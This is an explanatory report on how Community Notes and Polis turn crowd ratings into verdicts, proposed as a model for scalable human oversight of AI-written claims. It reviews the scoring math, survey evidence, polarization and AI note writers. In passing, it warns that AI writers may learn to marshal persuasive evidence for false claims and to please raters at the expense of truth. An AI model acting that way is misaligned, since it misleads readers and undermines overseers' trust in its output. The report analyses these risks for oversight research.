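# Bridging-based rating systems as a model for overseeing AI claims

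## What bridging-based rating is and why it is proposed for checking AI

Bridging-based rating uses many people's ratings to decide which statements to publish. A statement passes only when people who usually disagree with each other endorse it, so a large majority from one side is not enough. The main working example is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short, sourced comments on posts they think are misleading, other volunteers rate the comments, and X shows the public only those endorsed by raters who usually disagree. Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems write these comments, and AI now writes about half of those the public sees. Community Notes has therefore become a live trial of a broader proposal to have a mixed crowd of people judge what AI writes.

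### The life of a note

An X account called Shadow of Ezra posted that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as code for methamphetamine in a well-known phone call with President Lyndon Johnson. No credible evidence supported this. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), a report from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, traces what happened to the correction to the post.

On the day of the post, a contributor proposed a note disputing the claim. Contributors are X users who have signed up for the program. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) lists the entry conditions as six months on the platform, a verified phone number and a clean record. Newcomers can only rate notes until enough of their ratings have matched the eventual verdicts. They can then write notes on any post, and ordinary users can request one.

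At this stage only contributors could see the Kennedy note. Each could rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful and tick reasons for the choice. X's scoring algorithm uses such ratings to give a note one of three statuses. A note starts as "needs more ratings", which means that the algorithm has reached no verdict. Helpful status (officially "Currently Rated Helpful") puts the note under the post for all users. Not-helpful status ("Currently Rated Not Helpful") means that raters have rejected the note. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who build and run the system at X, put the practical minimum at about 10 ratings for helpful status and 5 for not-helpful status (*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026). Even with enough ratings, a verdict requires agreement between people with different rating histories.

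The Kennedy note reached "helpful" status in about three hours. In March 2025, Shadow of Ezra then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of a Telegram channel to rate it "not helpful." About a day later the note dropped back to "needs more ratings" and disappeared from public view, and it still had that status when CJR published in June. The timing is consistent with the appeal having caused the drop, but CJR did not show that it did. New ratings can reverse a verdict, so the word "currently" in the official status names is literal. Meta runs a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads but limits these reversals. According to its *Community Notes* page, a published note can disappear and reappear for two weeks, after which its status locks.

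Most notes never get as far as the Kennedy note did. Miller and colleagues counted human-written notes that had either a verdict or at least 10 ratings, and found that 10.4 percent held helpful status and 9.0 percent not-helpful status. The remaining four-fifths had at least 10 ratings but no verdict. "Needs more ratings" therefore covers both notes that hardly anyone has rated and notes that many people have rated but disagree about. More ratings may help the first kind reach a verdict, but they may do nothing for the second.

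A note that raters haven't approved can still do harm if it leaks. CJR reported that a contributor proposed a note on an MSNBC clip of large crowds in Boston, wrongly dating the video to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz posted a since-deleted tweet based on them.

### Votes, averages and experts

The obvious alternative to bridging is to count votes, as the first version of Community Notes did. A note passed when at least 84 percent of its ratings were "helpful." If 90 of 100 raters belong to one political camp, a note that flatters that camp can pass and be shown to everyone without persuading anyone in the other. Raising the threshold doesn't fix this, because the result still depends on how many raters each camp has.

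A bridging algorithm uses raters' past ratings, so nobody has to declare a party. YouTube's *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos* explains that the system becomes more likely to show a note if many people who rated notes differently in the past now rate it helpful. X's version uses a statistical model that credits a note only for approval that a shared viewpoint cannot explain. In the example above, the 90 friendly ratings would count for little, but a few helpful ratings from the other 10 people would count for a lot.

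Twitter's own researchers, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), compared the two rules in *Birdwatch*. In December 2021 they surveyed 7,387 Twitter users, showing some of them misleading tweets alone and others the same tweets with a note attached. Notes picked by the 84 percent rule made people 22 percent less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 41 percent for notes picked by the bridging algorithm. Republicans also found the bridging notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about 3 points. The comparison probably overstates bridging's advantage somewhat, because the team used this same survey to choose its algorithm from several candidates. In a second survey, new notes picked by the algorithm reduced agreement by about 26 percent.

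Averaged star ratings have the same weakness as votes. Suppose four-fifths of raters give a note five stars and the rest give it one, for an average of 4.2. Everyone gives a second note four stars, for an average of 4.0. Ranking by average puts the divisive note first, and a bridging rule would reverse the order.

For years, platforms relied on expert fact-checking, which avoids the problem of lopsided crowds. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview with the design team, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues gave three reasons for trying another approach. Professional checks often took days, small teams could not cover the volume, and many people did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading. The third reason mattered most to them. A correct label changes few minds among readers who think its author is biased, and Wojcik and colleagues cite survey data in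 which about 70 percent of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favor one side.

The notes that volunteers agree on still rely partly on the work of professional fact-checkers. Mohammadi and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that one note in twenty cites a fact-checking organization, and that the share is higher on sensitive topics.

The larger drawback of bridging is that no note appears if raters who have disagreed before can't agree on one, whereas an expert panel can rule on a question that divides the public. The designers defend this on the grounds that a correct note informs few people if half the readers dismiss it as partisan, and may reduce trust in the whole system. CJR's reporters found that one account with more than 130,000 followers regularly posted vaccine misinformation but had rarely received a note, and one of the notes that did appear came twelve days after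 the post. The designers' defense and the reporters' finding both hold, because they concern different goals. Bridging selects notes that people across a divide will accept. Their acceptance is evidence that a note is accurate, but how strong that evidence is has to be measured, and the method can't help when people won't accept a true statement.

### From Birdwatch to AI writers

Twitter launched the system in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, with 500 participants on the first day and the notes on a separate website. In 2022 it began showing notes on the posts themselves, at first to a small random group of American users, as Twitter's *Building a better Birdwatch* announced. It extended this to everyone in the United States in October 2022 and to users worldwide in December, by which time Birdwatch had become Community Notes. Other platforms followed. Reuters' *YouTube tests context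 'notes' feature for videos* (2024) reported YouTube's trial in June 2024. On January 7, 2025, according to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, Meta announced that it would introduce notes and end third-party fact-checking in the United States. As of September 2026, Meta publishes notes only in the United States and is testing the system in 16 Latin American countries. TikTok opened its version, Footnotes, in July 2025 with nearly 80,000 qualified contributors and kept its fact-checking program, according to Presser (2025) in *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US*. On September 2, 2025, X (formerly Twitter) admitted the first AI note writer.

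### The oversight problem

AI safety researchers had for some time been working on methods that let people supervise AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult to check unaided. They call this scalable oversight. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) use the term for AI assistance to Community Notes raters. They propose that one AI attack a note and another defend it, while the human rater judges between them. Bridging itself fits the broader definition, since it combines small amounts of attention from many people into a verdict that no single supervisor would have time to reach.

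The records of the Community Writer, an AI note writer that X's Community Notes team built and the largest on the platform, show how much work AI can produce. Over four weeks in June 2026, it drafted notes on 76,787 posts from its biggest feed of candidate posts. Its automated filters discarded most of them, and it submitted notes on 8,981. Raters gave helpful status to notes on 946. Miller and colleagues built the filters to save volunteers' attention, which is the scarce resource in the system. People therefore judged notes on fewer than one in eight of the posts, after software had screened out the rest.

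A rater can check a one-sentence correction about the date of a video by opening a link, but a claim that depends on pharmacology or election law is much harder to check. Li and colleagues also warn that AI writers may learn to assemble an impressive body of evidence for nearly any claim, true or not. Bridging helps when people accept a false claim because it suits their side, since the other side will usually object and the note will fail. But if both sides lack the knowledge to see the mistake, they can sincerely agree on the claim, and the algorithm will count the note as a success. Adding more raters won't fix that unless some of them know the subject.

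The main reason for proposing bridging as a check on AI is trust. Li and colleagues argue that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, and that who drafts them matters much less. If so, people will still trust the verdict when AI writes the notes, provided that people with different views still evaluate them. A company that graded its own AI's claims would face the same suspicion as a platform that ran its own fact-checks.

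The argument has a gap, because raters can only choose among the notes they are shown. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* objects that power over the program is passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", whose bots favor some languages and topics over others. The rating form lets raters reject a bad note but not report that a note is missing.

### Three uses that need separate evidence

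Discussions of bridging and AI often run together three arrangements in which people play quite different parts.

In the first arrangement, AI writes notes and people rate them. In *World's First AI Community Note*, the developer nathanpmyoung describes how this worked for the first AI-written note to reach the public. Once enough users had requested a note on a post, the post went to the bot. One language model searched the web and summarized what it found, and a second drafted a note with a link. Further checks tested whether the linked page supported the draft, whether the original post was sarcastic and whether the correction was significant. The note that passed these checks went to X, where people rated it like any other. X has run this arrangement at scale for more than a year, so the evidence about it is by far the richest.

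In the second, the ratings train the AI. Li and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from community feedback, or RLCF. A model learns to predict how different types of rater would judge a draft, and the AI writing the notes is rewarded for drafts with high predicted agreement. X already uses a version of its Grok model further trained on Community Notes data. During such training, no person reads the individual drafts, and predictions replace human ratings. As long as the finished notes still go to human raters, they can catch errors that result from wrong predictions. If someone used the trained model elsewhere, for instance to answer questions, its output would not get this second check.

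In the third arrangement, people would rate an AI system's own answers. This arrangement matters most for overseeing AI in general, and it is the least tested. Users on X already reply to posts with "@grok is this true?" and read the answer without a panel of raters checking it first. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* describes research that found note requests, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch. A second team also saw fewer proposed notes and speculated that chatbots may be replacing notes, but said its data did not show cause. If that guess is right, people are moving from notes, which go through bridging-based rating, to chatbot answers that don't.

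Extending the method to those answers takes more than adding rating buttons. A note makes a point or two under a public post, where thousands of people see the same text and ten of them may rate it. A chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs and contain a dozen claims, and often only one person reads it. Raters have responded well to AI-written notes, but those are short, sourced corrections that have already passed a set of filters, so the results are limited evidence that a crowd can judge whatever an AI system says.

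Anyone who wants to build such a check, or to decide whether to trust one, first needs to know how scattered ratings become a single score, whether that score still rewards agreement when raters split into hostile camps, and whether the notes that win agreement are accurate. A running system also needs a way to handle notes that only a few people have rated and to withstand raters who are biased or who act together. Once AI writers apply, someone has to decide which of them to admit and how many notes each may submit, and then find out how human raters respond to their notes. It also matters whether the ratings can be used to train and revise an AI writer without teaching it to please raters at the expense of the truth, and whether any of this can carry over from notes to the answers that AI systems give directly.

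## How ratings become a score

Community Notes ratings form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note, and almost every cell is empty. In the pilot data that Wojcik and colleagues used to build the scoring algorithm, about one cell in 700 held a rating. The typical note had four ratings, and the typical rater had given eight. Two notes rarely share the same raters, so a note's raw approval rate depends heavily on who happened to see it. The team chose matrix factorization, which replaces the table with a few estimated numbers for each rater and each note. One of the note's numbers becomes its score.

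### The four terms of the model

The algorithm first turns each rating into a number. "Not helpful" becomes 0, "helpful" becomes 1, and "somewhat helpful" falls halfway between them, at 0.5. The model then predicts the rating r that rater u will give note n as a sum:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The term μ is the same for every rating and reflects how readily raters in general say "helpful". The rater's intercept, i_u, measures lenience. It is high for someone who marks nearly everything helpful, so that person's approval adds little to any particular note's score. The rater factor f_u and the note factor f_n are positions on one line. Their product, f_u · f_n, represents shared viewpoint and is positive when rater and note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, i_n, is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it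 as the helpfulness score.

Suppose μ is 0.17, a rater's lenience is 0.10, the note intercept is 0.30 and the note factor is 0.5. For a rater with a viewpoint factor of +0.8, the model predicts 0.17 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.97, a nearly certain "helpful" rating. For an equally lenient rater at −0.8, the last term becomes −0.40 and the prediction drops to 0.17. The model attributes the whole disagreement between these two raters to viewpoint.

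Film services use the same technique to guess what each customer will like, so they need the full prediction, including the personal part. Community Notes discards the personal part and keeps i_n, which is the same for everybody.

The model derives the line from the ratings alone. If two raters keep giving opposite ratings to the same notes, the model can reduce its errors by placing the raters on opposite sides of zero, and it places the notes accordingly. Which side is positive is arbitrary, since reversing every sign leaves all the products unchanged. In American data the line looks a lot like the left-right political divide, but Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, caution that the factors summarize rating behavior and may reflect disagreements unrelated to party.

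The model could use several lines instead of one. When Wojcik and colleagues added a second, the error on ratings they had held back for testing fell only from 0.076 to 0.073, so they kept one and expected to add more as the contributor base grew. A one-line model cannot measure agreement across any other divide. If raters also split between, say, city and countryside, and that split has little to do with the main line, a note that appeals only to city dwellers from both political camps would appear to have broad appeal.

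### Why the intercepts carry a heavier penalty

To find the numbers, the algorithm minimizes a quantity called the loss:

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 (f_u² + f_n²)

The squared errors push the predictions toward the actual ratings. The other two parts are penalties on large values, so the model uses a large number only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty on an intercept is five times the penalty on a factor of the same size.

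That difference in penalties is much of the reason the system favors notes with support from more than one camp. Suppose only people at +1 have rated a note, all of them "helpful", and again let μ be 0.17 and lenience zero. The remaining 0.83 could come from the note's intercept, its factor, or any mixture that adds up to 0.83. All of these fit the ratings perfectly, so the ratings alone don't distinguish a good note from one that a single camp happens to like. The choice therefore depends on the penalties. Putting everything into the intercept adds a penalty of 0.15 × 0.83², or about 0.10, while putting everything into the factor adds about 0.02. The mixture with the smallest total penalty puts one-sixth into the intercept and five-sixths into the factor. The intercept is then about 0.14, which is a low score despite unanimous approval from one camp.

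If people at −1 also rate the same note "helpful", the note factor can no longer explain the approval, because a positive factor raises the prediction for people at +1 and lowers it for people at −1 by the same amount. Only the intercept raises both predictions, so the model has to increase it despite the higher penalty.

Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavy penalty because they considered it worse to show a bad note than to miss a good one. The penalty also keeps scores low for notes with few ratings.

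### From the fit to a verdict

Before fitting the model, the algorithm discards notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. In the pilot data, this removed more than half of the notes and more than half of the raters, but less than a quarter of the ratings. It left 7,088 notes, 3,261 raters and 124,241 ratings.

The algorithm fits the model by gradient descent. It starts from initial values, predicts every known rating, and then shifts μ and each intercept and factor slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this until further shifts bring no real improvement. A rater's position depends on the notes that person has rated, and a note's position depends on its raters. A note's score can therefore change without any new ratings on it, because its raters have since rated other notes and their positions have changed.

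The algorithm uses the first fit to label each note provisionally. Notes with an intercept of at least 0.40 count as helpful, those at −0.08 or below count as not helpful, and the rest stay at "needs more ratings". The algorithm then drops raters whose record fails the tests in Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, fits the model again on the remaining ratings, and applies the same thresholds. In the pilot, the second fit used roughly half of the raters and ratings from the first and scored 5,787 notes.

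X later added a condition on the note factor. To appear in public, a note must have an intercept above 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and +0.5. A note that raters like very much still fails the factor condition if its support is strongly one-sided.

### Two notes worked by hand

The rule is easiest to follow in a case small enough to solve on paper, with no penalties, μ set to 0.17, lenience set to zero, and raters split into two camps at +1 and −1.

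Twenty people rate note A. All sixteen from the +1 camp say "helpful", and all four from the −1 camp say "not helpful". The model matches these ratings exactly when 0.17 + i_n + f_n = 1 for the first camp and 0.17 + i_n − f_n = 0 for the second. Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.33, and subtracting them gives f_n = 0.5. The note has 80 percent approval, but it stays hidden because its intercept, i_n, is below 0.40 and its factor, f_n, is at the limit.

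Note B has ten raters from each camp, and seven in each camp rate it "helpful." Both equations have 0.7 on the right, so i_n = 0.53 and f_n = 0. X would show this note, although its overall approval is ten points lower than note A's.

In this two-camp example, the intercept is the plain average of the two camps' approval rates, minus μ, so the size of each camp doesn't affect it. If 1,600 people from the +1 camp had approved note A instead of 16, its intercept would still be 0.33. Under a vote count, those extra supporters would have raised the note from 80 percent to more than 99 percent.

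Restoring the penalties doesn't change either verdict. If they apply once per rating, and μ and the rater positions stay fixed, note A's intercept falls to about 0.28 and note B's to about 0.46.

By the same arithmetic, a note can pass even if most of one camp rejects it, so "both sides endorsed it" only loosely describes what the score requires. If all ten raters in one camp call note C helpful and only four of ten in the other do, the average approval is again 70 percent, and the intercept is 0.53, the same as note B's. Its factor is 0.30, well inside the limit, so X would show it. A note with unanimous support on one side would need about 14 percent approval on the other to pass without penalties, and about 26 percent with them. The limit on the factor excludes more such notes if the camps sit closer to the middle, because the note factor then has to be larger to fit the same split. With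 camps at +0.7 and −0.7, a gap of 70 percentage points already reaches the limit.

An intercept rises with approval from both sides of the divide, but enthusiasm on one side can offset much reluctance on the other. Whether this is acceptable depends on the score's purpose, and another system's designers made a different choice.

### Polis and the veto of a small group

Polis is an open-source web tool for large public discussions. Its most consequential use has been in Taiwan, where participants in the government's vTaiwan process used it to debate how to regulate Uber. Users submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe how the software uses those votes to group participants and then calculate a score.

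Polis records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and fills each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. After removing participants who voted on fewer than seven statements, it compresses the table of votes into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike lie close together. A clustering method then divides the map into two to five groups. The software tests each number of groups to find which gives the tightest and best-separated groups, and switches to a new number only after it has come out best four times in a row. *It Takes Three to Converse*, a 2026 study of 119 Polis conversations, found that the current software allows fewer than five groups in small conversations.

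For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one-half when a group has not voted, and keep a few votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. Polis then multiplies all the groups' estimates together. Small and colleagues call the product group-aware consensus. *Group Informed Consensus*, from The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, gives the same formula under a slightly different name.

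If the two camps in the example were the two Polis groups, note A would score 17/18 × 1/6, or 0.16. Note B would score 8/12 × 8/12, or 0.44, and note C 11/12 × 5/12, or 0.38.

| Note | Helpful votes, camp +1 | Helpful votes, camp −1 | Overall approval | Note intercept | Note factor | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| B | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
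| C | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Both methods put the divisive note A last. They differ on B and C, which have the same intercept but different Polis scores. Polis multiplies the groups' agreement rates, so uneven support lowers the score. Two groups at 70 percent give a larger product than one at 100 and one at 40. If one group is almost entirely opposed, the product is close to zero however much the others agree. The Computational Democracy Project wants a single small group united against a statement to be able to keep it from scoring high. Note A still scores 0.16 only because the formula treats the four opposing votes in one group as weak evidence. With a hundred opponents and no supporters in that group, the note would have scored about 0.01.

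The veto is the best argument for Polis as a model for oversight. If the people most affected by a false claim form a small group, averaging can let the majority overrule them, which multiplying mostly prevents. The score is also easy to audit because, once the groups are known, anyone can reproduce it with a calculator, whereas calculating a note intercept requires fitting a model jointly to the whole dataset.

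The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary a great deal with how the software draws the groups. If the clustering split the reluctant camp in two, with note C's four supporters in one group and its six opponents in the other, the note's score would fall from 0.38 to 0.10 without any vote changing. The number of groups matters even when approval is the same in all of them. Ignoring the small correction for low vote counts, 70 percent approval in every group gives 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five, so a fixed cutoff for publication would require higher approval in conversations with more groups.

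Matrix factorization does not need to divide raters into groups. It can place a rater anywhere on a line, so someone near the middle does not have to be assigned to a group. Wojcik and colleagues saw this as an advantage over Polis because it avoids the assumptions of clustering. The model also corrects for lenience, which the Polis formula does not, and it suits the way people rate on X. Polis chooses which statement each participant sees next, and many participants vote on dozens, while contributors to Community Notes mostly rate whatever they come across while using the app. If Polis filled the gaps in the pilot table with averages, those averages would make up more than 99 percent of the entries it used to draw its map.

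The Polis score therefore better suits a few hundred people working through a common list of statements, while the intercept better suits a huge stream of notes from which each person chooses what to rate. AI developers have already used the Polis score on a common list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a language model's behavior. The researchers then kept the top-scoring statements, up to a limit of 95 distinct ideas. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. If two groups agree equally, a score of 0.70 means about 84 percent approval in each.

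A designer can also choose how strong the veto should be. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) ranks proposals by their approval in the least favorable group, which would give 0 for note A, 70 percent for note B and 40 percent for note C. It then generalizes this rule with a setting, α, that controls how much extra weight the less favorable groups receive. When α is zero, the score can be ordinary overall approval. As α grows, the score approaches that of the least favorable group. The groups can come from demographic data, from clustering as in Polis, or from continuous positions like the rater factors on X. Someone building a check on AI claims therefore has to decide whether to place raters on lines or in clusters and, separately, whether to score by averages or vetoes.

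### How Twitter's researchers tested the algorithm

Wojcik and colleagues ran surveys on Twitter to find out whether the notes that the intercept favors help readers, since the arithmetic only shows which notes those are.

The researchers used data from the first 45 weeks of the pilot, in which 2,558 people wrote 15,368 notes. By December 2021 they had eight candidate algorithms for ranking notes. They collected 75 recent notes that at least one candidate ranked in its top fifth. They were left with 38 after removing notes they could not test fairly or safely, such as those on deleted tweets or on tweets that made sense only as part of a thread.

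Users were randomly assigned to see a tweet either alone or with its note, so a difference in agreement between the two groups measures the effect of the note. Both groups said whether they thought the tweet was accurate, whether they agreed with its main claim, and whether they agreed with the note's main claim. A third group saw the tweet and the note and judged how helpful the note was.

Notes picked by the voting rule were no more persuasive than the candidate pool as a whole. They reduced agreement by 22 percent, the same as the average note picked by any of the eight algorithms.

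The second survey, in April 2022, covered 15,935 users and 46 new notes, all selected by the winning algorithm. The algorithm's measured effect fell from 41 percent to about 26 percent, probably partly because the team had chosen it using the December results. But the April survey also used a lower threshold, which admitted notes that scored too low for public display and would reduce the average. It included no notes picked by voting, so the direct evidence that bridging beats voting comes from the 38 notes in the December survey.

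In the April results, the share of people who strongly disagreed with the tweet's claim rose from 29 to 44 percent when they saw a note. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how much a note reduced agreement. Bridging had narrowed the partisan gap in opinions of the notes relative to voting, but nearly 80 percent of Democrats still found them at least somewhat helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

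But notes made no significant difference when the researchers asked whether the tweet was accurate, instead of whether people agreed with its claim. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accept the correction but still call the tweet accurate because they feel it expresses a larger truth. That is plausible, but it means the main result depends on which question is asked. Agreement is probably the better measure for a note that corrects one specific claim, but it still measures persuasion, so a convincing note that was wrong could have scored just as well.

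A later experiment measured behavior during ordinary use of Twitter, so its result doesn't depend on survey wording. The company showed notes to some randomly chosen users and not to others. Users who saw a note on a post were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet it. Delays in the data pipeline put some users in the wrong group, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

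Bertani and colleagues, working outside the company, later studied the switch from the voting rule to bridging on February 28, 2022. They compared English-language notes from the eight months before the switch with notes from the seven months after. When they applied both rules to the notes, bridging gave a verdict on a smaller share. They also had ten outside evaluators judge each of 160 notes, half from each period. Notes from the later period scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. The researchers also drew the notes without regard to status, so their test compares what people wrote before and after the switch, not what each rule selected. Even a clear difference would therefore be little evidence about the algorithm.

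### What X has added since 2022

The surveys tested one model with two thresholds. X now runs several models and extra rules around the same equation, so the survey results apply more to the core of the current system than to each of its verdicts.

According to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the official scoring guide, X fits the model separately to different subsets of the ratings. The Core model covers notes rated mainly in places where the program is well established, such as the United States. An Expansion model covers places where the program has recently launched. Topic models use only the notes and ratings on one subject. They leave out the step that removes unreliable raters, because it would discard too many of the few ratings available.

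The same revision added a second way for a note to get not-helpful status. The two-camp example shows why X might want one. With μ at 0.17 and no penalties, a note's intercept falls to −0.08 only if the two camps' average approval is 9 percent or less. A note that 40 percent of one camp and 20 percent of the other found helpful would have an intercept of 0.13 and stay at "needs more ratings", although most people on both sides had rejected it. The new rule uses the ratings directly, and gives a note not-helpful status if at least three raters on each side of zero have rated it, their average rating is 0.4 or lower on each side, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or lower.

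Further checks can block or delay a note. Raters can tick "incorrect" as a reason for rejecting a note, and if raters whose positions made that tick unlikely choose it more often than expected, X raises the threshold the note must meet or blocks it. A separate statistical model, described in Community Notes' guide, predicts whether a note that has just qualified will soon lose its status. X holds every qualifying note for at least 30 minutes, and doubtful ones for up to 180, while more ratings come in. The prediction can delay a note but not reject it, because matrix factorization still decides the final status.

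X has also started testing a "Gaussian Model" to replace part of the Community Notes scoring system. The model could lead to many more helpful notes being shown, but for now only a random test group sees the notes it selects.

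## How the score behaves when raters are polarized

The scoring model does not specify what its line of disagreement represents, so researchers have to infer it from other evidence. What the line represents determines which kinds of disagreement a note must overcome to be shown.

### What the line measures

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, compared the line with political positions in 13 countries. *Science Advances* published a later version in 2026 as *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. The researchers refitted the core model to the 1.88 million notes and 135 million ratings that X had released by March 1, 2025. Because raters are anonymous, they studied the accounts whose posts had attracted notes. They estimated each account's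 politics from the members of parliament it followed, then used an expert survey of political parties to convert the estimates into two scores, one for left-right position and one for hostility to elites and institutions.

If the line is political, notes on left-wing posts should fall on one side of zero and notes on right-wing posts on the other. About 95 percent of notes on posts by Republican members of the US Congress had a negative factor, and about the same share of notes on Democratic members' posts had a positive one. The match was weaker across all American accounts. Given one note with a negative factor and one with a positive factor, the left-right positions of the posts' authors would identify which was which about 82 percent of the time.

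The sources that contributors cite show the same pattern. Across 109 American news outlets, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a correlation of 0.74 between an outlet's political slant, as rated by the company Ad Fontes Media, and the average position of the contributors who cited it.

In other countries, the line mostly followed the main political divide. When the researchers repeated the pairwise test using each country's divide, the success rate ranged from 73 percent in Israel to 85 percent in Poland, averaging 81 percent. In Japan and Brazil, the line reflected attitudes toward elites as well as left-right politics, so two Japanese raters on opposite sides of zero may disagree more about institutions than about party.

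The line also points the same way in every country, although nothing in the model requires this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute it to people who rate notes from several countries. About 60 percent of raters of Japanese notes had also rated an American one, while only 7 percent of raters of American notes had rated a Japanese one. Because the model is fitted to all countries at once, a Japanese rater's position can depend partly on their opinions of American posts.

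### How divided the raters are

*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted the model on a larger release from June 2026, with 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million raters. When all raters are plotted together, their positions on the line form one hump around zero, because the model's penalties keep people with few ratings near the middle. Among raters with at least 50 ratings, the positions form two separate groups, and the split is sharper among those with at least 100. The most active tenth of raters supply 61.5 percent of all ratings, so the people who most influence the line are also the most visibly divided.

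The scoring rule may affect how people rate. Bertani and colleagues fitted the model to ratings from before and after the 2022 switch to bridging and found that the two camps became less distinct over the months after the switch. A separate analysis of who approved of whose notes also found that contributors divided less cleanly into two opposing blocs, although the share of negative interactions rose from 32 to 39 percent. Both changes also appeared among contributors who were active throughout.

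A banner had told contributors about the new rule, so they may have started judging notes with the other side in mind. But the program was also growing and changing, and there was no comparison group. The rise in negative ratings is plausibly explained by the rules for newcomers, who earn the right to write notes when their ratings match the eventual verdicts. Bertani and colleagues suggest that spotting a flaw and rejecting a note takes less work than checking that its sources support it.

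### How a popular note stays hidden

Suppose 40 people rate a note, 30 from the camp at +1 and 10 from the camp at −1. Twenty-seven people in the larger camp and only one in the smaller camp rate it "helpful", so it has 70 percent approval. Its intercept, calculated as for notes A, B and C, is (0.90 + 0.10)/2 − 0.17 = 0.33, which is too low for helpful status.

Now ten more people from the smaller camp rate the note, and seven of them say "helpful". Overall approval is still 70 percent, but approval in the smaller camp has risen from 10 to 40 percent. The intercept rises to 0.48, and the note can appear.

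X also has a gate called FIRM_REJECT. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the American think tank R Street Institute, describes it as a flag for notes whose early ratings are sharply split along political lines. A flagged note may have dozens of ratings, most of them favorable, and still not be shown publicly. It stays at "needs more ratings" and doesn't receive not-helpful status, because raters from the other side could still rate it favorably.

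Elsewhere, the same study describes flagged notes as ones that more ratings could not rescue. This conflicts with its first account, and a designer would need to know which is right before sending more raters to such notes. The arithmetic above supports the first account, provided X reconsiders the flag as ratings arrive. A one-sided record can mean that the other camp read the note and rejected it, or that hardly anyone in that camp has rated it. More raters from that camp would help only in the second case.

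The FIRM_REJECT gate appears to hold back many notes. R Street examined 31,464 AI-written notes, about 22,500 of which had no verdict. It classed 7,040 of those as having too few ratings and the rest, roughly two-thirds of the undecided notes, as blocked by the gate. The study doesn't give the same breakdown for notes written by people.

### Which subjects lose coverage

Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes into subjects by keyword and compared how often X showed the notes in each. Across all subjects, X showed 10.85 percent of notes. The last column of the table gives the average size of the note factor on the left-right line, so a higher number means a sharper political split.

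| Subject of note | Notes | Share shown | Left-right split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| COVID and vaccines | 45,692 | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Climate | 12,247 | 8.7% | 0.48 |
| Elections | 127,544 | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 26,955 | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 6.3% | 0.40 |

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern in earlier American data, where 39.0 percent of notes about scams were shown publicly, compared with 6.0 percent of those about presidential candidates and parties. Politicians from opposing camps had similarly low rates. In Brazil, fewer than 1 percent of the annotated posts by either President Lula or his predecessor, Jair Bolsonaro, had a note shown publicly, compared with 33 percent for one popular conspiracy account in the United States.

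The figures for individual accounts are probably too low, because the researchers could collect only posts that were still online. Authors had deleted 33 percent of posts with a displayed note, compared with 15 percent of other posts with proposed notes. The figures by subject come from the text of the notes, so deleted posts don't affect them.

The low display rate on elections is probably partly due to people writing worse notes about them, since AI-written notes on political posts have reached the public more often than human ones. But Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74 percent of accurate notes about that year's American presidential election never appeared.

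Some gaps in note coverage have little to do with polarization. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) studied 2,250 posts about vaccines for which someone had proposed a note. 382 Americans saw the posts without the notes and rated how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check. Notes were displayed on 9.3 percent of the posts judged easiest to check and 5.0 percent of those judged hardest. The rate was lowest, at 4.6 percent, for claims that were both hard to check and believable.

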